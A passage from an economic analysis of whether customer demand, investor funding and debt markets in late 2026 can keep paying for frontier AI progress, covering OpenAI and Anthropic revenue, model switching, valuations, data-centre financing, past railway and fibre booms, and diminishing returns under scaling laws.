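Only customers' willingness to pay extra for a better model directly rewards a developer for advancing the frontier. Use and spending can both double without a better model, for example if a company gives an old model away or accountants start paying for something programmers have had for two years. Investors can fund a lot of research based on what they expect customers to do, but those expectations can change much faster than customers do.

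### Use and spending

In November 2026 OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Use by companies is less widespread. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, both writing in August 2026.

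Spending has grown much faster. Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October in a filing with the American securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's latest figure is less certain. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The Wall Street Journal quotes unnamed people as saying it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

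OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so the figure can be well above what it has earned. Its actual revenue from July to September was about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, according to one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

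The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable either. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the full price. It also estimates that the combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Adding Anthropic's October figure to OpenAI's $50 billion gives roughly $131 billion, about a quarter more after three months. At that pace revenue would double every nine or ten months. That is clearly slower than in the spring and early summer, when it doubled in about four months, a rate that companies of this size have almost never reached.

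Cloud companies, which rent out computing, reported even faster growth than a year before. The market was worth $167.7 billion in the third quarter, up 55% on a year earlier, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39%, Microsoft Azure's by 48% and Google Cloud's by 103%, though Google's figure includes sales of its own AI chips to other data-centre operators.

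Some of this counts the same demand twice. If a bank pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays part of it to a cloud company for computing, and that part appears again as cloud revenue. The research firm behind the cloud figures estimates that AI services make up about a third of the market, or about $56 billion in the quarter. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If most of that went to cloud companies, Anthropic could account for about a sixth of their AI revenue.

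Investors disagree about how long the growth will last. In November they bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest public offering ever. In a Bank of America survey that month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

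### What happens to sales when a better model appears

The ideal evidence of how much extra buyers will pay for a better model would be monthly prices and sales for each model, which would show how much more customers spend on the best one than on the runner-up. Revenue totals don't show this because they combine old and new models. The next best evidence is how sales change after a developer releases a good or disappointing model.

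OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6, which users liked, in September 2026. Later that autumn it released GPT-6.2, which had a more mixed reception. Revenue then stopped growing for two months and ended nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the new model for much of this, and *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the stall to the release.

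Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% between the first and second quarters to about 47% between the second and third. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that users disliked several of Anthropic's models from that period, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, impressed them. On this account, customers were moving to whichever company had the better model.

The timing of OpenAI's revenue growth is weaker evidence than it seems that buyers pay for better models. Quarterly revenue rose by nearly 50%, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* connects the rise with demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. But GPT-6 was on sale only for the last month of the quarter, and You and Bye put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion before GPT-6 came out, so the model can explain at most the later part of the rise. OpenAI was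 also selling more agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and cutting prices aggressively, which may have attracted some customers.

A better test began in late September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The model was clearly the best available, according to thezvi, who expected sales to recover. By the end of October the run rate was about 25% above the $65 billion reported for the end of July, which is not yet much of a recovery. But Opus 5.5 had been on sale for only about five weeks, and large companies often take longer to change suppliers.

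Over a longer period, revenue has grown in bursts when models became useful for something new. OpenAI earned a reported $28 million in 2022, when it mostly sold access to GPT-3. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its run rate to $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. According to You and Bye, the next burst may have come when coding agents became good enough for everyday work, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in three months.

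These bursts are the best evidence that better models bring in more revenue, since nobody would have spent billions of dollars on GPT-3. But they come when a model crosses a threshold of usefulness, and a developer can improve a model for a long time without crossing one. Some of the growth also comes from diffusion, the gradual spread of existing models to new customers, which You and Bye expect would keep revenue rising for a while even if progress stopped.

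### How easily customers move

Developers face more pressure to keep improving their models when customers can easily switch suppliers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), many of Anthropic's large clients have no long-term contract, and most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites Ramp data showing that in April Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time. Because the lead can change within months, both companies have a strong reason to release better models.

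They are also trying to make switching harder. By the third quarter, more than half of the customers who had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the previous year were using both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. A company that has trained its staff on one supplier's tools and built its own software around them will probably tolerate a model that is slightly behind, so its spending partly reflects how hard it would be to leave.

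Switching also matters to the persistence claim because it gives developers a reason to improve their models even when total demand is flat. Suppose customers spend a fixed $100 billion a year on AI and always choose the best model at a given price. Each developer could still gain a great deal by pulling ahead of its rivals. If the usual methods stopped producing better models, the first company to find a new method that worked could take much of the market. The argument for persistence therefore doesn't require customers to spend more each year, but it does require them to prefer better models strongly enough to switch, and the winner to stay ahead long enough to earn back the cost of the search.

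The revenue gap between Chinese and American AI companies doesn't show how strong this preference is. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, but this could be true whether buyers pay a large premium for the best models or almost none. If Chinese models did the same work for a tenth of the price, they could be doing as much work as the American models while earning a tenth of the revenue. Many Chinese models are also free to download, so other companies earn the money from running them, and some foreign buyers avoid them for legal or security reasons.

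### When the price falls

Developers usually charge less for an existing capability over time. Whether customers then spend more or less on it depends on how much more of it they use.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year having a model check contracts, and the price of a check falls fivefold. If the company now checks eight times as many contracts, it spends 8/5 as much as before, or $1.6 million. If it checks only three times as many, it spends 3/5 as much, or $600,000. Use has to grow fivefold just to keep spending level. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst, Rolfes, who applies the same reasoning to Anthropic: it can outrun falling prices if use grows faster than the price per token drops. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually charge by the token.)

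Anthropic's existing customers have so far been well above the break-even point. The company reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%. As The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains, this means that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, including those who cut back or left. Some of them may have moved to more expensive models, so the figure doesn't isolate the response to price. It also describes early customers in the year coding agents took off, and there is little reason to expect later customers to increase their spending ninefold.

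After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Epoch AI argued that greater efficiency raises spending on computing. Many commentators had concluded that developers would buy fewer chips, because DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with about a tenth of the computing that comparable models needed. Epoch AI expected developers to buy more, because better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile by getting a better model from the same computing. It also argued that better algorithms let customers afford more and better AI services, which can replace other things they pay for, especially human labour. Spending on AI computing had already risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient, which fitted this view.

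Supporters of this argument often cite the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it. Epoch AI considered the paradox a poor basis for a forecast. More efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, but people with more fuel-efficient cars mostly spend less on fuel.

The argument depends on an elasticity of substitution greater than one, which means that when AI becomes cheaper, buyers shift enough spending to it from other things that its share of the total rises. Ordinary computing met this condition for decades and then stopped. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, while the cost of a calculation fell enormously. After the dot-com crash in 2000, the share declined even though computers kept getting cheaper and better. Epoch AI suggests that markets had become saturated,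 and gives the example that a person with one mobile phone gains little from a second.

Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this for longer, because it could replace workers across the economy. American employers spend about 60% of GDP on labour, and the country spends about 0.6% on computing hardware, so computing's share could grow a hundredfold if AI can eventually do nearly everything people do. Epoch AI accepts that if AI stays at roughly the level of a chatbot, the market would fill up and greater efficiency would reduce spending.

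This makes the argument harder to use in support of the persistence claim. Spending keeps rising because better models keep opening up new uses. If a method stops producing better models, fewer new uses appear, prices continue to fall, and the revenue meant to fund a successor could stop growing just when developers need it most. Most American firms told the Census Bureau that they don't use AI yet, so wider adoption would reduce the effect, perhaps for several years, though those firms would be paying for models that already exist.

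### Signs that demand is softer than it looks

Many companies that buy AI can't yet show that it makes them money. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37% of firms reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large firms using agents widely rose from 27% to 40%.

Programming is the use with the strongest sales, but even there only part of the benefit reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Programmers may be using the extra code for things these counts miss, such as internal tools or safer software. But a finance director who pays for three times as much coding and sees hardly any more sales will eventually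 question the spending.

In June, Axios reported that companies were pushing back against the cost of AI. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some freely available models were just as good. He is one executive, and Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the following quarter. Still, the kind of switch he described would stop demand from rewarding progress.

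Another worry is that AI companies sell to each other, so their revenue partly consists of their own investors' money. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which are also its investors, suppliers of computing and competitors. Amazon and Google mostly passed on purchases by other customers and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. They also invest in Anthropic, which has promised to buy huge amounts of computing from them. This circular flow of money makes cloud revenue a worse guide to final demand, but it distorts Anthropic's own figures less. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took 89% of the revenue in a group of 34 AI start-ups, and that their totals include money they have to share with Amazon, Google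 and Microsoft.

An unknown amount of Anthropic's revenue also comes from other developers who pay for Claude's answers to train their own models on them. Anthropic has been trying to limit this, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). These buyers have good reason to want the best model, so in a sense they pay for progress. But they use its answers to build cheaper competitors, and Anthropic will lose the sales if it stops them.

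The strongest reply to these doubts is that large companies say they will keep paying. Between May and July 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% expected to raise it over the next year. If the sample were random, this would suggest that no more than about 2% of such executives were planning cuts.

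Stating an intention doesn't commit anyone to spending, though, and the people PYMNTS surveyed run technology departments and seldom ask for smaller budgets. They answered before OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn. Many expected to wait years for their AI spending to pay off, so their budgets, like investors' expectations, depend on a belief about the future that disappointing results could change. The survey also doesn't show what the money will buy, and an executive could raise the AI budget by a third and spend all of it on a model from last year.

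### Models that are good enough

Most customers may eventually be satisfied with existing models, much as most airline passengers were satisfied with the speed of ordinary jets. How much a better model is worth depends on how often the cheaper one fails and how much each failure costs.

Suppose a failed programming job costs $200 in an engineer's time to redo. If the cheap model fails on 20% of such jobs and the better one on 10%, the better one saves $20 a job on average, and a sensible buyer would pay up to $20 extra for it. If an invoice error costs $5 to correct, and the cheap model gets one invoice in 100 wrong and the better one gets one in 200 wrong, the better one saves an average of two and a half cents an invoice. The better model halves the errors in both cases, but the improvement is worth almost nothing per invoice. Even a model that made no mistakes on invoices would be worth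 only five cents more per invoice than the cheap one.

Developers already sell to both kinds of customer. In October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs half as much as two of its other models and is meant for high-volume tasks such as processing invoices. As models improve, more kinds of work will reach the point where further improvement hardly matters. But better models can also attempt longer and more valuable work, where failures are expensive. The strength of the "good enough" objection therefore depends on whether valuable new tasks appear faster than old ones stop benefiting from better models.

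OpenAI's flat sales after GPT-6.2 don't show whether buyers will pay for better models. Customers may already have had as much capability as they needed, or they may have cared about quality and refused to pay extra because GPT-6.2 wasn't much better than GPT-6. The second explanation fits the mixed reviews better, and it would support the view that demand rewards progress.

There would be clearer evidence that buyers are satisfied with existing models if outside testers found a new model much better than its predecessor, at a similar price, but its release did little for sales over six months or so. A shrinking price gap between the best model and the next best would also suggest this, as would customers using more tokens every month while moving their spending to cheaper models. The objection would look weak if companies instead moved most of their work to each new top model within weeks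 and paid more for it.

Even if most customers were satisfied with existing models, a few large buyers might still pay for the most capable ones. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of well over $1.5 billion each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Their needs could influence research spending more than those of a billion people who use ChatGPT for free. Relying on so few buyers is also risky, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

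AI developers also want better models for their own use. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, which the company claims it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. Customers or investors still have to fund this work.

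## Whether developers can earn and borrow enough to keep going

Developers can run short of money for research even when customers want better models and pay well for them. One reason is that most of the benefit of an invention usually goes to people other than its inventor. Another is that developers have to order chips and sign leases for a new data centre years before anyone pays to use the models trained there, and until then they depend on investors and lenders.

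### Who keeps the benefit

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why inventors find it hard to capture much of the value they create. An idea can cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. It is also hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Arrow concluded that private companies would spend too little on research. In a well-known example from AI, Google's researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build the models behind ChatGPT, probably the most serious competitor Google had faced in decades.

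David Teece argued in 1986 that imitators often earn more than innovators because an invention needs other things before it makes money, such as factories, a sales force and repair services. If the invention is easy to copy, whoever owns these "complementary assets" can take much of the profit. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. General Electric and others, which already sold equipment to hospitals, took the market, and EMI left the business within about eight years.

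For AI developers, the complementary assets are mostly data centres and cloud platforms, which belong to much larger companies. Some of these companies also own shares in the developers. Amazon has nearly 15% of Anthropic's shares and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*. The profit these companies take may still fund AI progress, since they invest in AI developers and run their own laboratories. Money that customers save by moving to a free model is less likely to fund research.

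Inventors can often manage on a small share of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value that technological advances created in the second half of the twentieth century, yet they kept innovating. But few of those inventions cost as much to develop as a frontier model, and an AI developer's share has to cover the next training run and the data centre it needs.

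### How long a lead lasts

A developer has to earn back the cost of a model before rivals catch up. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and brings in an extra $1 billion a month, after running costs, for as long as it is clearly the best. The developer makes $2 billion if the lead lasts eight months and loses $2 billion if it lasts four.

Much of the pressure comes from open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have often matched the capabilities of expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. Investors have noticed this competition, and AI shares fell when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its cheaper Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to Investing News Network's *AI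 Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026).

Proprietary developers also undercut each other. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it might do so again, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI said the cuts had increased use, but more use doesn't always bring in much more money. Peterson's *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) gives figures from Vercel, a cloud platform that passes customers' requests to many different models. Between June and July 2026, the number of OpenAI tokens going through Vercel nearly doubled, while their value at list prices rose by only about 15%. These figures cover one month on one platform, so they are weak evidence of OpenAI's total sales.

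Open-weight models have limits as competitors. Somebody still has to pay for the computers that run them, and Peterson points out that developers might stop giving their models away once they are close to the frontier and have something valuable to sell.

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether cheap models must eventually catch up with frontier models. They compare a developer that spends exponentially more on compute every year with one whose budget never grows. Better chips and algorithms improve both developers' models, but the cheap model improves more slowly. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, the gap eventually closes because both models approach the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap can last forever, provided the measure rises fast enough with compute. The required rate is very low, roughly the logarithm of the logarithm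 of compute, and the time horizon easily rises faster than that.

Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. If a task has n independent steps and a model fails each with probability e, it completes the task with probability (1 − e)^n, so it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/e steps.

Suppose a frontier model fails one step in 1,000 and a cheaper model fails one in 500. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 99% and 98% of the time. The longest tasks they can complete half the time are about 690 and 350 steps. If both models become ten times more reliable, the gap in success rate on the ten-step task shrinks from about one percentage point to a tenth of a point, while the gap in task length grows from about 350 steps to about 3,500. Customers with short tasks would then have almost no reason to pay for the frontier model, but those with long tasks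 would have more reason than before.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that extra spending on compute gives a developer only a temporary advantage if there is a ceiling on what customers value, and a lasting advantage if there isn't. Their results describe the long run, and the gap between developers can widen for years before it closes. They assume that improvements in algorithms reach everyone, but a developer that keeps its best ideas secret could stay ahead for longer. In a winner-takes-all contest, such as bidding for a contract that goes to the best model, even a tiny lead might be worth a lot.

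The high cost of computing currently protects leading developers, because a rival that knows exactly how a frontier model works still needs tens of thousands of chips to build one. If a successor to LLMs needed much less computing, rivals could copy it more easily once they knew about it. Its discoverer might therefore earn comparatively little from it, even if it cut the industry's costs more than any other discovery would, and this could weaken the incentive to look for one.

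### What the valuations require

Investors have put enormous prices on the leading developers, and Peterson works backwards from these prices to the revenue that would justify them. He solves this equation for R_T, the revenue a company needs in year T:

λP = sum over years 1 to T of [R_t × m_t / (1 + r)^t] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T]

- P is the price investors put on the whole company, $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. λ is the fraction of that price that the business has to justify, which Peterson first sets at 1.
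- R_t is revenue in year t. It starts from run rates of $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic and grows by the same percentage every year. T is ten years.
- m_t is the cash margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment, including the cost of training new models. It rises in a straight line from −10% to 25%.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking risks. At 15%, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 25 cents today.
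- The part after the plus sign is the value of everything after year ten, on the assumption that cash flow then grows by g, or 2%, a year forever. Anyone who doubts this can set q below 1.

On these assumptions, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.321 trillion in year ten, which means growing by 49% a year for ten years. Anthropic would need $1.469 trillion, which means growing by 41% a year. The research firm Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI software and services to be about $1.04 trillion in 2026, though it defines the market somewhat differently.

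The result depends mostly on cash earned after year ten. At a 25% margin, OpenAI's $1.321 trillion of revenue leaves $330 billion of cash in year ten. In the equation, all the cash after that is worth 330 × 1.02 / 0.13, or about $2.6 trillion in year-ten money. That is worth about $640 billion today, or three quarters of the $852 billion price.

Peterson's other cases give very different answers:

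| Assumptions | OpenAI, revenue needed in year ten | Anthropic, revenue needed in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| Final margin of 40% instead of 25% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Discount rate of 10% instead of 15% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Both of these changes | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Negative cash flow for the first five years | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion |
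| Half as much value after year ten | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |

The discount rate makes the most difference because it enters the calculation twice. At 10%, a dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents instead of 25, and the cash after year ten is worth almost 13 times the year-ten cash instead of about 8 times. The rate depends on the returns investors could earn elsewhere as well as on AI. In 2026 the American central bank raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, Investing News Network reports, and the yield on ten-year government bonds reached 5.04%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). Developers could therefore find it harder to raise money even if their technology and sales met expectations.

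Doubling starting revenue lowers the reference requirement by only 2% to 3%, so the rapid growth since Peterson's starting dates has little effect on it. OpenAI's expected losses matter more. The Financial Times reported on a private presentation that projected a cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, whereas Peterson's reference case has the company making about $15 billion in its first five years. Using that deficit in Peterson's equation raises OpenAI's requirement to $1.632 trillion.

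Developers could also earn money from advertising, consulting and scientific discoveries. OpenAI's advertising business recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Consulting seems unlikely to be enough, since a services business as large as Accenture would supply only about 3% of the cash that either company needs in the reference case. Scientific discoveries could be worth more, but Teece's problem applies to them too. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the production cost of one protein system by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share.

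Peterson's calculation can't show whether the valuations are right, or what investors believed when they paid them. It also requires much more than the persistence claim does, because a company can keep doing research without justifying a trillion-dollar price. If its shares fell by 80%, the shareholders would lose heavily, but the company would still have the cash it had raised. To raise more, it would have to give up a larger share of the business. A company worth $1.25 trillion can raise $20 billion by giving new investors 1.6% of the business. At a tenth of that value, it would have to give them about 14%.

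### The state of finance in late 2026

The largest sums come from the big technology companies, which can pay for AI with income from their other businesses. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta passed $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and the companies expect a total of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion.

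These companies used to pay for their data centres easily from the cash their businesses generated. But in the third quarter, capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies Fitzgerald follows had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

The companies still plan to spend more. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027, while JM Financial, an Indian brokerage, projects $935 billion. Google has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Asked about the cost, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said, "We can fund this plan." He may well be right, but spending this much makes the companies more dependent on lenders.

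Lenders are already nervous about the weaker borrowers. The price of insurance against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached record highs in November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a company that borrows heavily to rent out AI computing, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18%. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), an article on a German investment site, puts CoreWeave's debt at about $47 billion. If the company had to refinance all of it at 18%, it would pay more than $8 billion a year in interest. It doesn't have to refinance everything at once, but new data centres financed at that rate would need to be extraordinarily profitable to be worth building.

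Suppliers have also taken on some of their customers' risk. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion. According to the German article, Microsoft earned about $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter, about as much as OpenAI earned from all its customers. If so, investors' money paid for nearly everything else OpenAI did.

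OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion on computing through the end of the decade. At the end of September it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and was making an operating loss of about $13.5 billion a quarter. At that rate the money would last nearly two and a half years, although an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, and the commitments would require far more money. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and later lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion.

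Anthropic is in a stronger position but has less freedom to cut its spending. It raised $107 billion when it listed in November. Peterson cites a September Reuters report that it had infrastructure obligations of at least $518 billion over about a decade, about 80% of which it must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Those required payments average about $41 billion a year, roughly half its October run rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the total was some $900 billion by the time of the listing. This figure may cover more than the earlier one.

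Professional investors became much more pessimistic about this spending in the autumn. *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected a large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months, up from 30% in October. A record net 38% thought companies were investing too much. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reports that the fund managers ranked an AI bubble first among unlikely dangers to markets, followed by a debt crisis at one of the big cloud companies.

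The question about spending cuts covers even cuts that don't signal a collapse in funding. Microsoft, for example, had already lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Only 3% of the same fund managers expected a recession.

By late November the American chip index was 40% below its 2026 peak, even though Nvidia's revenue had doubled. But share prices swing too much to be a reliable guide to whether developers can raise money. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November, and they fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026). By 3 December they were 45% above the offer price. They had risen by more than half in eight days, and Anthropic's long-term prospects can hardly have improved that much in that time.

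### If the money stops

If two or three of the largest cloud companies cut their spending sharply and investors refused to provide new money, the companies that need frequent loans, including many neoclouds and start-ups, would probably fail first. They would stop building, and some of their data centres would pass to lenders. Chip orders would fall within a few months.

Large developers would then have to make cuts. They could limit free use, postpone the biggest training runs or close research projects that were far from making money. Anthropic couldn't save much on computing in the short run because many of its contracts are fixed. It would have plenty of computers but less money for people, and long-shot research into new methods would be an obvious thing to cut. OpenAI may be able to cut more of its computing spending, since TechCentral.ie describes its commitments as non-binding, but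 its suppliers would then lose business.

Much would survive if developers ran out of money. Published methods and open weights would remain available to everyone. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. New owners who bought the equipment cheaply could rent it out for less, which would help universities and small companies test ideas they can't afford to try now. Researchers would still have their training, but teams would break up and some people would leave the field.

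A funding crash would mainly stop computing capacity from growing, and most existing capacity would stay in use. If LLMs had already stopped improving, the crash could even help the search for a successor for a while, provided somebody still paid the researchers.

### After the railway and fibre booms

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Construction kept rising until 1847, because companies had already started work and could demand further payments from shareholders. The companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised. Still, the network grew from roughly 2,400 miles in 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850 and about 9,000 in 1860. Investment didn't boom again until the 1860s.

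After the financial panic of 1893, railway companies that owned about a quarter of US track went bankrupt. In Schmookler's figures, 20 years passed between the peak in railway investment before the panic and the next peak.

Telecommunications companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the late 1990s, much of it borrowed, partly to lay optical fibre for internet traffic. Traffic grew quickly, but not as fast as capacity, and by 2002 most of the fibre was unused. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, filed for the biggest bankruptcy in American history up to then. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78% and took until 2015 to regain its peak. Cisco, which made much of the internet's equipment, passed its old sales record in about four years, but its share price didn't pass its 2000 peak until December 2025. In 2022 American broadband companies invested about $102 billion, which their trade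 association called a 21-year high.

Internet users suffered much less than investors. The unused fibre made it cheap to send data, which benefited services such as YouTube, founded in 2005. But progress in the underlying technology slowed. Engineers at Bell Labs later estimated that the record capacity of a single fibre rose by roughly 80% a year during the 1990s and closer to 20% a year after about 2002. Physical limits explain part of the slowdown, so the crash can't account for all of it.

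In these cases, people kept using what the boom had built. Use recovered within a few years if it fell at all, while investment took one or two decades to recover. AI developers would have a harder time relying on existing equipment, because railway track and fibre last for decades while a chip becomes outdated in a few years. If the industry stopped buying chips in 2027 and didn't start again until 2040, researchers would have very little useful equipment left for most of the 2030s.

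### Collapse or consolidation

Many people on Wall Street expect a much milder slowdown in spending than the sharp cut that Bengio and colleagues warn about. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reports a Wall Street veteran's argument that limits on spending would be "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Slower building would presumably leave less unused capacity and bad debt if sales disappointed.

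Globes reports that Morgan Stanley expects the AI investment boom to make 2027 a good year for taking risks, and that Goldman Sachs expects American shares to rise by 17% over 12 months. These forecasts deserve some suspicion, because each bank earned more than $110 million in fees from Anthropic's share sale and would like to sell shares for other AI companies.

Even if banks stopped lending, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could consolidate the industry by using the large profits from their other businesses to buy failing developers or hire their staff. If the four halved their planned spending for 2026, they would still spend about $365 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, a year of rapid progress. AI budgets seem very unlikely to fall back to those of the 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems.

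Consolidation would still make it harder to find a successor to LLMs. Five independent developers can try five different approaches, including some that the other four think are foolish. If two of them bought the other three and cut costs, they would probably keep the projects closest to what already sells.

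## Diminishing returns to computing power and research effort

Developers who can keep raising money still have to turn it into better models. Each generation of models has needed far more computing power than the last, and people who look at the same figures often disagree about how much the increase improved the models. They disagree partly because they measure progress in different units.

An activity has diminishing returns when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. If f(x) is the output from an input x, the slope of f gets smaller as x grows. Output can still rise without limit, as it does when f(x) is the logarithm of x, which has diminishing returns everywhere.

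Whether returns diminish can depend on how output is measured. Suppose a model gains one point of capability each time its developer multiplies compute by ten. Measured in points, returns diminish quickly, since the fifth point takes 10,000 times as much extra compute as the first. But if each point multiplies what customers pay by 20, returns measured in revenue increase.

### What ten times the compute buys

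In a scaling law, more compute reduces only the part of the error equal to a / C^b, where C is the amount of compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020 and found that b was about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible error (1 − 10^−0.05), and removing half of it takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

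Under such a law, progress can be steady only if compute keeps multiplying. A developer that multiplies its compute by five every year removes about 8% of the remaining error each year. A developer that adds one unit of compute every year removes 3.4% of the remaining error when it goes from one unit to two, but only 0.5% when it goes from nine to ten.

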